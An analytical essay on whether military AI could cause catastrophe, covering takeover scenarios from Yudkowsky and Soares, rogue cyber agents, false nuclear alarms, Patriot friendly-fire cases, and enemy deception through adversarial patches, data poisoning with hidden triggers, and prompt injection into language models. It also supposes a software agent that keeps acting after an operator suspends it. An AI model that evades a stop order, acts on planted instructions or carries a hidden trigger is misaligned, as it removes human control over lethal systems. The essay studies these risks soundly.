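Their estimate of production limits dates from the early 2020s and seems less reliable now. In Ukraine, drones account for about 70% of Russian casualties, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. But a state has kept those drones supplied for years, while a rogue system would have to find its own supplies.

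Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, make this point about physical weapons in general. They compare a single rogue platform to an industrial accident, because a robot needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance. This counts strongly against premise 4 if the system has to do all the killing itself, but less if it only has to start a war, since human commanders on both sides would then provide the fuel and ammunition.

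Dubber and Lazar think this limit doesn't apply to cyberweapons. They imagine a state building an agent that plans and runs its own attacks, to threaten electricity, fuel and water supplies. The agent could copy itself to other machines and would have no supply lines to cut. In 2025 they found AI tools that could handle, or nearly handle, every stage of a cyberattack except the last, where the attacker decides how to use its access and acts on that decision. They expect governments to field such agents before testing them fully. Small states especially might want one to retaliate automatically.

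Such an agent would not need to be superintelligent, which directly supports premise 4. Still, Dubber and Lazar's case depends much more on how software spreads and what states would aim it at than on the agent's goals. They also set a lower bar for catastrophe than Maas and colleagues do, with the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed around 230,000 people, at the bottom of their scale.

### Whether a superintelligence would need the weapons

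Some of the people who most fear misalignment think the military route hardly matters. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that a superintelligence might not need robots. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, a supplement to the book, they suggest that a couple of human assistants with access to a biology laboratory could be enough. In the book's example story, as retold in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, an AI releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, which people then rely on the AI to cure. Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer the story as a specific prediction. They also think companies may well put AI in charge of fleets of robots anyway.

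Their view follows almost directly from their definition of superintelligence. MIRI (2024), the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, defines it as AI that substantially surpasses humans in every strategically relevant activity, including military ones. Such a system could presumably acquire military force on its own, so receiving weapons from a government would do little more than save it some time.

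The shortest-route claim is more plausible for weaker systems. Suppose that causing a catastrophe takes less capability from inside a military command network than from an ordinary office computer. Military access is then decisive only for systems capable enough to do it from the network but not from the office computer. Less capable systems could not cause a catastrophe deliberately even with the access, and more capable ones would not need it. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that the military route is the shortest, in the sense of requiring the least capability, and still think other routes more important.

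The gap matters less if AI systems cross it within months, because few armies will have had time to install them. Christiano similarly wrote in 2019 that his scenario assumed fairly broad deployment and that faster progress made this less likely. The gap could also be narrow if AI systems don't need to be smarter than people to defeat humanity. Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* that they could do so if they came to rival humanity in numbers and resources. They would need no weapons at the start, but they would need time to build up, and a government that gave them control of an army would shorten that time.

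### Singer's objection

The strongest challenge to premise 1 concerns nuclear weapons. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026), the defence analyst P. W. Singer argues that no government is likely ever to let a machine make a launch decision. He was responding in part to a King's College London study in which language models used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. He says such simulations assume that a leader has already handed over the decision or asks an AI what to do.

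Singer's main reason is political. Leaders would not let an AI pick a Supreme Court justice, let alone make the most important decision of their lives, and autocrats guard their authority even more closely. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the power to order a nuclear launch. Armies also have little use for AI in nuclear decisions, because AI is most useful for finding things that move, and nuclear targets are large and mostly chosen beforehand. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. He adds that enemies could manipulate a system's inputs and that developers have no data from nuclear wars to train it on.

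This argument is persuasive on formal launch authority. The procurement evidence is weaker than it looks, because a government that wanted to automate a launch would probably not publish a request for proposals. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system also counts against the argument. But Perimeter is only one system, and Singer's claim about living leaders fits what nuclear governments have said in public.

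Singer is less convincing about advice, which Premise 1 also covers. He says leaders would not blindly follow an AI against their own judgment, but an AI system that supplied the facts behind a leader's judgment will rarely have to contradict it.

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article, shows how this can happen. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. According to the Hindustan Times, an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public material with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and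 sent it out. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air.

TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* reports that officials looked at the underlying information only shortly before the operation and found that the cargo identification was wrong. One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have reacted. People made every decision, and nobody had formally delegated anything to the chatbot. Its error still influenced a possible confrontation between two nuclear powers, because it reached the planners as ordinary intelligence. As far as anyone has reported, the error was a pure malfunction. Officials caught it, which counts against premise 5.

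Singer would probably accept much of this. In the rest of his article, he argues that AI makes humans more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms races, misjudgment and weapons that leave less time to decide. His objection to premise 1 applies to launch authority but not to advice, but the dangers he considers realistic do not require a misaligned system.

He also grants that armies are quickly automating conventional war, and gives the Iran war as an example. In Ukraine, if recent reports are right, drones now choose individual targets. A Russian drone that killed three civilians in July 2026 appears to have picked its own target after operators sent it towards a petrol station, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports a Ukrainian developer's account of ten drones that attacked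 Russian soldiers after losing their communications link.

Maas and colleagues expected technical and organisational obstacles to slow many militaries' adoption of AI for about a decade, and thought that conspicuous early failures could reduce enthusiasm for it. So far, the United States has not reacted that way. The Minab strike came in February 2026, and in June Donald Trump ordered the military to speed up its adoption of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command twelve days after CNN published its story about the Chinese ship on 18 September. Premise 1 looks secure for conventional forces and for advice, at least in the United States.

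### The time available to stop it

A person in the chain of command can stop a bad order only if they notice it and have time to act. Military Times' *The military's fabled 'human in the loop' for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) uses the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982, to illustrate how people stop noticing. The manufacturer relied on an operator to confirm each treatment. But the machine halted so often, with such uninformative error messages, that operators got used to pressing a key to continue, sometimes dozens or hundreds of times a day. Software flaws in the machine, which had no AI and no goal of its own, led to six overdoses, three of them fatal.

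Advice can similarly weaken an operator's judgment. In a fictional scenario in Military Strategy Magazine, an officer doubts an AI system's report of a hostile attack. The system replies that the risk to NATO forces grows by 42% with every minute of delay, and another system drafts strike orders that nobody requested. The officer has no quick way to check the 42% figure, which could come from either a badly calibrated system or a misaligned one that stood to gain from a strike.

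How much time people have to intervene depends on the task. Eurasia Review's article on loss of control reports that when the UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a cyber test in July 2026, it ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The article treats this as a success, and the response was fast enough for a laboratory. A warning of nuclear attack leaves far less time, and Singer expects hypersonic weapons to cut it to less than ten minutes. Premise 5 is therefore much stronger for early warning than for a plan to board a ship, which officials could still call off while the aircraft were in the air.

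Even a timely order to stop may not work. In a hypothetical case from the same article, an operator finds that a logistics system is using unreliable data and suspends its authority to redirect shipments. The main interface confirms the order, but the system had delegated part of the work to a software agent, which keeps issuing changes through a separate service. A programming error or an agent evading the order could cause this, and the operator would see the same confirmation in both cases.

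## Brittle classifiers and false alarms

The argument that military automation could lead to catastrophe still holds if "faulty" replaces "misaligned" in its fourth premise. The simplest example of a faulty system is a faulty classifier. A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as "missile" and "not a missile", and has no goal of its own. It could start a catastrophe only by labelling something harmless as an attack when the people or software receiving the label had the power to respond.

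### How a classifier can be confidently wrong

A classifier learns from labelled examples which patterns go with each label, and it usually does well on new inputs that resemble those examples. Distribution shift occurs when the inputs in use differ from the ones in training, perhaps because of unusual weather, a new enemy weapon or a sensor in a new place. A system that copes badly with such changes is brittle. Oliver Guest's *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* (Rethink Priorities, 2023) defines brittleness as an inability to adapt to novel situations or to handle edge cases missing from training.

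The classifier's confidence score may give no warning that this has happened. Many classifiers compute a raw score for each category and convert the scores into percentages that add up to 100. With two categories, the confidence in "missile" is 1/(1 + e^−d), where *d* is the raw score for "missile" minus the score for "not a missile". A difference of 7 gives 99.9%. Since the formula only compares the two categories, an object unlike anything in the training data can still get 99.9% if it looks more like the missiles than like the harmless examples. Engineers can add a separate test for unfamiliar inputs, but they have to guess beforehand which kinds of unfamiliarity will matter.

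This is a serious problem for nuclear early warning, because no sensor has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack. Developers have to rely on test launches, simulations and data from other kinds of conflict, and they cannot measure how often a detector would catch a real attack. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, adds that little data exists from nuclear crises, so a system trained on other crises could misread the signals in a nuclear one. Engineers can trace how a rule-based program reached its output, but it is much harder to find out why a neural network produced a given output. Operators might have neither the time nor the information to challenge the network's output.

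Automation bias makes operators less likely to question a system's output. People reasonably trust a system that has usually been right, but they tend to extend that trust to unfamiliar cases, where the system is least reliable. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* found that system interfaces contribute to the bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years as a psychologist working on the US Army's Patriot air defence system to conclude that people are very poor at supervising automation for long periods. He quotes a general's description of the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

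The Pentagon's planned software for combining missile-warning data could put operators in a similar position. The Defense Innovation Unit's request for proposals, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, requires results within five seconds of the data's arrival. The software is supposed to find patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone", which an analyst would struggle to check in time. The request does require transparent reasoning and a record of where the data came from. The software's alerts, each with a confidence score, could go to human analysts or straight into automated workflows.

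### The chance that an alarm is real

Even an accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. As an illustration, suppose that a real attack comes on 1 day in 1,000,000, that the detector catches 99% of attacks, and that it gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that an alarm is real is

(0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 1%.

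Over a million days, there would be about 100 false alarms and one attack. An operator who dismissed every alarm would be right 99% of the time, but the one mistake would be disastrous.

Requiring two detectors to agree makes alarms far more reliable if their errors are independent. The pair would give a false alarm only once in 100 million days and still catch 98% of attacks, so about 99% of its alarms would be real. But if both detectors run the same model, some inputs will fool both. If a tenth of each detector's false alarms are shared, the pair gives a false alarm on about 1 day in 100,000, and the chance that an alarm is real drops to about 9%.

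| Illustrative arrangement | One false alarm about every | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 27 years | 1% |
| Two independent detectors that must agree | 274,000 years | 99% |
| Two detectors that share a tenth of their false alarms | 274 years | 9% |
| One detector with a tenth as many false alarms | 274 years | 9% |

A single detector would need 10,000 times fewer false alarms to match the independent pair. A military that replaced two mediocre, independent detectors with one excellent AI model would probably be worse off.

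The United States has long relied on this kind of independence. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate report (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), calls the pairing of heat-sensing satellites with radars a critical design feature of the warning system. A reflection that causes a false detection by an infrared sensor is unlikely to cause one by a radar as well. If a single AI model interpreted both feeds, the sensors would still be independent, but a fault in the model could make both warnings wrong at once, a common-cause failure.

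The calculation also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. If a crisis raised the chance of attack to 1 in 1,000 a day, an alarm from the single detector would be real about 91% of the time. A leader who only believed the chance was that high would be just as confident in the alarm, and could be badly mistaken. A crisis would probably also bring jamming, unusual flights and missile tests, so false alarms might become more common just as leaders became more willing to believe them.

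Assuming only one false alarm in 27 years is optimistic. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences on possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, about one every four days. Four led to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in more senior officers. One of these was caused by a falling rocket body, one by a real Soviet training launch, and two by computer failures. None reached the final level, where the president joins.

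### Early-warning alarms, 1960 to 1983

On 5 October 1960, the radar at Thule in Greenland reported a massive Soviet attack to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, with 99.9% certainty. It had detected the rising moon. According to *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015), the radar had correctly detected something large coming over the horizon where an attack would appear, but no designer had considered the moon. Staff recognised the alarm as false. Some accounts describe calm checks, and others a "sense of panic". Engineers had a reliable fix within weeks. A modern classifier would have no trouble with the moon, because its developers would know to include moonrises in its training data. Developers in 1960 would not have known to do this, so their classifier might have reported an attack with the same certainty.

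On 9 November 1979, software simulating a Soviet attack somehow fed into NORAD's live warning display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not aboard. An aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, to say that some 250 missiles were coming, then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when a third call reported that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive dates these calls to 9 November, though some accounts connect them with the false alarms of June 1980.

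Independent sensors stopped this false alarm. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that neither the radars nor the satellites showed an attack. Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that tensions were low, so staff were sceptical from the start. A better classifier could easily have made things worse. Its developers would have had no real attacks to train it on, so they would have used simulations like the one on the screen, and it might have classified that simulation as a real attack with high confidence. A record of where the data came from would have been more useful than a better classifier.

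In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip caused false warnings of a missile attack. NORAD constantly sent test messages to other command posts to check the circuits. These had the same format as a real warning, but with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip randomly changed some zeros to twos. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), by the arms control researcher Pavel Podvig, reconstructs the 3 June alarm. At 2:25 a.m., a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two incoming missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Two minutes after the first reading, the duty controller sent crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Another display later showed 220 missiles as having already landed. The alert lasted 33 minutes, during which a Pacific command aircraft took off.

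Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts recognised the data as false within minutes. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and the displays at different posts showed different attacks. Podvig is less impressed, because operators gave considerable weight to a screen of random numbers even though they could see the sensor data. The fault recurred on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

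AI analysis at NORAD would not have prevented these alarms, because the chip corrupted the message after the analysis. Software that watched for odd messages might have caught them. Podvig asks what would have happened if the operators had seen an assessment from a sophisticated algorithm instead of a number. A call to NORAD might not have established whether the alarm was real if nobody there knew how the algorithm had produced the assessment. Software that turns conflicting data into a coherent picture poses another danger, because the incoherence was one of the clues that the attack was false.

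The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 is the closest of these cases to a modern classifier error. Software interpreting satellite images mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false because an American attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles and because the system was new. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) points out that he did so during a period of high tension over American plans to deploy missiles in Europe.

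Messmer's claim that Petrov saved the world from inadvertent escalation is probably too strong. The computer sent its alarm up the chain automatically, several command centres above his would have assessed it, and Soviet forces did not plan to launch before nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. Still, he made the right call without knowing how the others would react. A modern image classifier trained on enough examples of sunlit clouds would probably have avoided the error. But the satellites were new, so those examples might not have existed, and Petrov doubted the alarm mainly because of his beliefs about how a country would start a nuclear war, which no satellite image could show.

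### Patriot in 2003

Patriot shows that distribution shift does not require machine learning. Its automatic mode used rules from Safeguard, a system the Army had built to intercept missiles at the edge of space at the start of a nuclear war. Patriot operated lower down, in skies full of aircraft. Hawley and his colleagues had found the rules too brittle for that setting, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode at all. It changed its approach after the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for people to control each step of an interception.

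In March 2003, at the start of the Iraq War, Patriot classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. Commanders then ordered launchers onto standby so that someone would check again before firing. About a week later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare, but the system was still in automatic mode and a launcher fired at once. Hawley explains that the interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and instead found a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Between these two incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery and destroyed it without hurting anyone.

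The Defense Science Board (2005), an expert panel that advises the Pentagon, blamed equipment that identified friendly aircraft very poorly, weak communications that left batteries isolated, and Army training that taught crews to trust largely automatic software. The Army had designed this reliance on automation for heavy missile attacks, but Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles during the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of about 1 in 20,000. But as with nuclear alarms, real threats were so rare that even this low rate made friendly aircraft two of the eleven targets that Patriot fired at.

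After the F/A-18 went down, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without specific permission, and they did not fire again during the war. Better AI might have told a Tornado from a missile, or filtered out the false track. But the identification problem was already known. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing saying that exercises had shown the rate of positive identification was too low. The Army could have reduced the risk without waiting for a better classifier, which might also have made crews more inclined to trust the system when it was wrong.

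### Normal accidents or high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. *Machine Failing* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, summarises the reasoning. In a complex system, parts interact in unexpected ways, so the people closest to the problem need freedom to respond. In a tightly coupled system, a small fault spreads quickly, so someone at the centre needs control. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled places conflicting demands on its managers. Perrow called the resulting accidents normal because they come from the structure of the system, not because they are frequent.

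Researchers who studied the US Navy's aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines took a more hopeful position, known as the high-reliability view. These organisations had excellent safety records with dangerous and complicated technology, which the researchers attributed to respect for experienced operators, a habit of learning from failure, and an ability to centralise or spread authority as the situation required.

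Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear forces in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. These forces had as much reason to be highly reliable as any organisation, but he found a long series of near-accidents. According to the National Security Archive, he treated the alarms of 1979 and 1980 as normal accidents and criticised officials for blaming cheap chips or individual mistakes instead of the design of the warning system. He also argued that a false alarm could have gone much worse if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

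The 1980 alarms fit Perrow's theory well, because a message meant to make the system more dependable by checking its circuits gave it a new way to fail. The bomber crews' second alert on 6 June also suggests that the organisation had not learned much in three days, though it did learn later. NORAD changed the message's format and installed a display showing what it was sending, while Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data under most conditions. The researcher Bruce Blair wrote in the early 1990s that later warning failures had not triggered alerts.

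This gives the high-reliability view some support, but only for failures that resemble earlier ones. Carrier crews launch and land aircraft every day and can learn from small mistakes, whereas nobody can practise on real nuclear attacks. Ding also notes that researchers often studied military operations in which safety did not have to compete with other goals, as it does in combat.

Ding thinks both theories start too late, since the most important safety decisions come during software development. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. The software lost precision when it ran for a long time. Technical staff had already written a fix but hadn't treated it as urgent, because they didn't expect crews to leave the computer running for so long. Better communication between developers and users would have exposed that mistake. Ding's theory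 explains the Patriot failures better than Perrow's, because people already knew about most of the faults. Perrow's better explains the false alarm the moon caused at Thule. An AI classifier could fail in either way, but a neural network's errors are harder to anticipate, and software that responds in seconds leaves less time to contain them.

### Why no false alarm has started a nuclear war

Decades of false alarms have not caused a nuclear war, which is good evidence that a faulty warning is not enough to cause one by itself. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because senior civilian and military leaders controlled many further steps before an attack. GAO, Congress's auditor, told legislators in 1985 that the false warnings had brought forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both could be right, because starting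 a bomber's engines may be premature without being close to a launch.

But the absence of war does not show that the chance was tiny. If each of five serious alarms (Thule, November 1979, two in June 1980, and September 1983) had carried a 45% chance of war, all five would still have ended peacefully about 5% of the time. The true risk was almost certainly far lower, but the evidence for that is what we know about the safeguards, since five peaceful outcomes are too few to establish it. Those safeguards might not work as well during a war, with less time, or if several sensors relied on the same model.

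The history therefore supports the claim that a malfunction can produce a convincing false warning of an attack without any misaligned system, but a catastrophe also requires the checks to fail. The Patriot shootdowns show how checks can fail when a crew has a minute to act, little outside information and a system that fires unless somebody stops it. The comparison with nuclear weapons is limited, because an air defence battery is supposed to fire quickly and a government would be far more cautious about a nuclear launch. It would be most relevant if a government delegated part of the response to a machine, or if a leader came to depend on a machine's assessment as much as the Patriot crews did.

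Human checks can also fail when the machine is right. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Its Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. Ding partly blames the display, which didn't show the rate of climb. In March 2026 CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* reported that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American jets, whose six crew members all survived. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* suggested that a Patriot missile system was responsible, but sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* suspected a piloted fighter. If those sources were right, a person may have made the mistake, not an automated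 system.

People can provide a check on alarms that is independent of the software. If staff wrongly accept 1 false alarm in 100, removing them makes a mistaken response 100 times more likely, assuming nothing else changes. But if they accept nearly every alarm because they trust the display, removing them changes little. Hawley says the military's requirement for "positive human control" has often meant little more than having somebody at the control station.

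Automating a later step could sometimes reduce the pressure to trust an early warning. Guest says the Soviet Perimeter system left the final choice to soldiers in a protected bunker, who could still retaliate after an attack, so leaders had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. A system that launched without those soldiers, or before any explosion, would remove that advantage.

Guest estimates that narrow AI systems, through all the routes he considers, make nuclear war over the next 30 years about 30% more likely. He attributes roughly 30% of that increase to delegation of launch decisions, including excessive deference to automated advice, which amounts to a relative increase of about 9%. He bases these figures on personal judgment, without a formal model, and assumes that no transformative AI arrives. The delegation risk he describes requires only brittle systems and people who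 rely on them too much.

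## Enemy deception as a third cause

The false alarms of the Cold War had chance causes, such as a moonrise, a failed chip and sunlight reflecting off clouds. An enemy who knew that an AI system had a similar weakness could exploit it deliberately and choose when to do so. The hostile goal would then be the enemy's, and the AI system could have exactly the goal its developers intended and no fault that ordinary testing would find.

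Enemy deception can be classed as malfunction, since a deceived classifier gives a wrong answer without pursuing a goal of its own. Broad definitions of misalignment, such as the one in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025), would also cover it, since nobody intends their classifier to be fooled. But neither label helps a military predict the error. Engineers can use a system's record to estimate how often it will malfunction, as long as conditions stay similar. An enemy, however, chooses when to cause an error, and how often that happens depends on the enemy's skill and motives.

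### Murphy's computer and Satan's

Anderson and Needham's 1995 paper *Programming Satan's Computer* gives the best account of this difference. It is about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages that computers use to prove who they are. A protocol may have only two to five messages and still be hard to get right. One from 1982 let the recipient of a message impersonate its sender, and nobody noticed for 12 years. Another flaw, in a protocol that Needham himself had helped to design, went unnoticed for 17 years.

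Anderson and Needham call a network under an enemy's control Satan's computer, because it may give answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". The more familiar kind is Murphy's computer, named after the law that whatever can go wrong will. The security expert Bruce Schneier writes in *Security Engineering* that a program for Murphy's computer has to cope with random errors and mistakes.

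One of their examples is a British bank that stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card, so that cash machines could check it while the bank's mainframes were busy overnight. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number, so a thief changed the account number on his own card to someone else's and withdrew that person's money with his own PIN, without breaking the encryption. Wear and tear would almost never turn one valid account number into another, so the bank could have tested thousands of damaged cards without finding the flaw.

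Independent warning sensors have a similar limitation. A second detector makes chance false alarms far rarer, as long as the two err independently. But suppose an enemy has a trick for each detector, and each trick works half the time. Both tricks will work in one attempt out of four, so the second detector only halves the enemy's chance of success. It is still worth having, because the enemy has to prepare two tricks. The enemy would also probably act during a crisis, when operators are more likely to believe an alarm.

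Deception can also mislead an investigator who is looking for misalignment. If engineers retrain a fooled classifier and the enemy switches to a new trick, the errors return in a different form. In the error log, this would look like a misaligned system working around the fix. The investigator could run an isolated copy of the system on inputs the enemy cannot alter. If the errors disappear, the enemy was probably causing them, although this test would miss a hidden behaviour that needs a particular trigger.

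### Forms of deception

Decoys and camouflage are the oldest forms of enemy deception. Armies used them to fool human observers and now have to fool software as well. General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, warned in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer convince anyone. He thought a decoy would also have to imitate a real aircraft's signature and daily routine.

An enemy can falsify a sensor's measurements without changing the object being measured. It can transmit radio signals that imitate a navigation satellite, or send back radar echoes of aircraft that do not exist. It can also break into the network. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a report for the research organisation RAND, point out that an intruder could alter data as it enters an AI system, as it leaves, or on its way to the display. The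 faulty chip of June 1980 accidentally altered data on its way to the display.

Adversarial inputs exploit the way a classifier adds up evidence. An attacker calculates how the score for the correct label responds to each pixel, then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the score. If changing one pixel by a small amount *ε* lowers the score by *εg* on average, changing *d* pixels lowers it by about *εgd*. With a million pixels, changes too small to see can change the label. An attacker can also print an adversarial patch, which makes a large change in a small area of the image, and stick it to a vehicle. Geist and Lohn note that such attacks do not require access to the target system, so keeping a model secret is only a partial defence.

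An enemy can also poison the training data. An insider or hacker could replace some examples, or the enemy could put false ones in public datasets and wait for developers to collect them. Geist and Lohn add that a state could, without any tampering, deliberately set a false precedent through its own behaviour. For example, a country that held a large exercise near a border every autumn might teach a warning system that massed troops mean an exercise.

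Language models are also vulnerable because they take in commands and documents as one stream of text and do not reliably distinguish them. An enemy can put an instruction in a web page or email that an analyst will ask a model to summarise, and the model might follow it by leaving out a fact or making one up. The chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo in spring 2026 was drawing partly on public material. No enemy seems to have caused that error, but one could plant a false manifest or a hidden instruction in the same kind of source.

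An enemy could also forge orders, which authentication should catch, or mislead leaders directly with deepfakes. Neither requires fooling a military AI system.

### Tyres on the bombers

In the clearest battlefield example, and one of the crudest, Russia laid car tyres across the wings of Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at its Engels-2 air base, as satellite images showed in autumn 2023. Some observers thought the tyres were there to protect the aircraft from drones. A year later Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, explained them differently, saying that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings (The War Zone, *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*). Some of the missiles Ukraine was using compare images from their seekers with stored images of their targets. DroneXL (2024) reported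 that by that October crews had put up to 20 tyres on each wing of Tu-95s at Olenya, an Arctic base.

Russia has also painted bomber silhouettes on the tarmac and repainted warships in its Black Sea Fleet. According to The War Zone, the repainting was very likely meant to confuse the target recognition of Storm Shadow missiles.

Nobody has shown that the tyres worked. Moore described a general weakness of computer vision and did not count missiles that missed. In the best-known attack on these bombers, in June 2025, Ukraine launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near four air bases, including Olenya, and hit more than 40 aircraft, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*. AI trained on aircraft in Ukrainian museums probably helped find weak points, but people flew the drones by video link. A person would recognise a bomber under tyres,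 so the raid did little to test whether tyres can fool computer vision.

Moore was more concerned about speed. If a military takes six months to retrain a model to recognise aircraft with tyres on their wings, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. Moore wanted troops near the front to label new images and have models retrained quickly. That would help against tyres, but it would also give an enemy more chances to poison the training data, because the enemy could stage what appears in the new images.

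### Patches in the laboratory

Researchers have measured subtler disguises more carefully, though mostly on computers. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020), a study with authors from the Dutch defence ministry and the research institute TNO, tested patches digitally added to aircraft in satellite and aerial images. It used average precision, a score that falls when a detector misses planes or reports ones that are not there. A patch a tenth as wide and a tenth as high as the box around the plane reduced the score to 37.8%. A patch of random noise the same size left it at 94.0%, so most of the drop came from the pattern rather than the area covered. A larger patch placed beside the plane reduced the score only from 99.0% to 83.3%.

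Adhikari and colleagues also explain why a human check might not help. In the workflow they describe, software scans the footage first and forwards its detections to an operator. The operator can reject a false detection but never sees a plane that the software missed, even though people can often spot the patches. *VFACamou* (2026) describes earlier adversarial patterns as easy for humans to notice, and reports a more natural-looking camouflage that reduced detection by several models.

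Printed patches have a mixed record. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) describes tests with large paper patches on and around cars, filmed from about 40 and 60 metres up. The patches cut the detector's confidence to between about 20% and 75% of its normal level, a result the paper credits to a 2022 study by Du and colleagues. Patches around the car worked best in digital tests, but patches on the roof generally did better outdoors. The attacker in these tests knew everything about the detector, which an enemy probably would not. A detector may also still report a car when its confidence is reduced.

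Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) got weaker results in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They limited their patches to colours a particular printer could produce and sizes that would fit on a vehicle's roof. In simulation, with the camera almost directly overhead, a patch hid the vehicle from one model 69% of the time from 19 to 30 metres up, but less than 4% of the time from 50 to 63 metres. Against four object detectors, no patch did more than 2.6 percentage points better than a plain object of the same size. The printed patches had no detectable effect, but the test was too small to rule out a success rate of up to 13.3%, and the simulation had predicted 12.1%.

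In another of their experiments, a single printable patch designed for every vehicle succeeded on 42% of 24 simulated images, while patches designed separately for each image succeeded on all 24. A printed patch has to work from any angle and height at which the drone flies, but an intruder who can alter the image file knows which image to change. Breaking into the network is harder than printing a patch, but it could make the deception far more reliable.

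These experiments all concern hiding something real. None made a warning system report missiles that did not exist, which is what a faked attack would require.

### Poison that needs clean data

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed in *Homeopathic Learning* that checking training data for poison can be harder than it sounds. They trained a small image classifier on correctly labelled pictures of the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, plus 500 pictures of 0 to 4 that each had a white patch in the corner and the false label "7". When they put the patch on pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier called them 7 only 9.8% of the time. When they repeated the training with 9,000 additional pictures of 0 to 4 that had correct labels and no patch, the rate rose to 60.5%. This second classifier almost never made the mistake without the patch.

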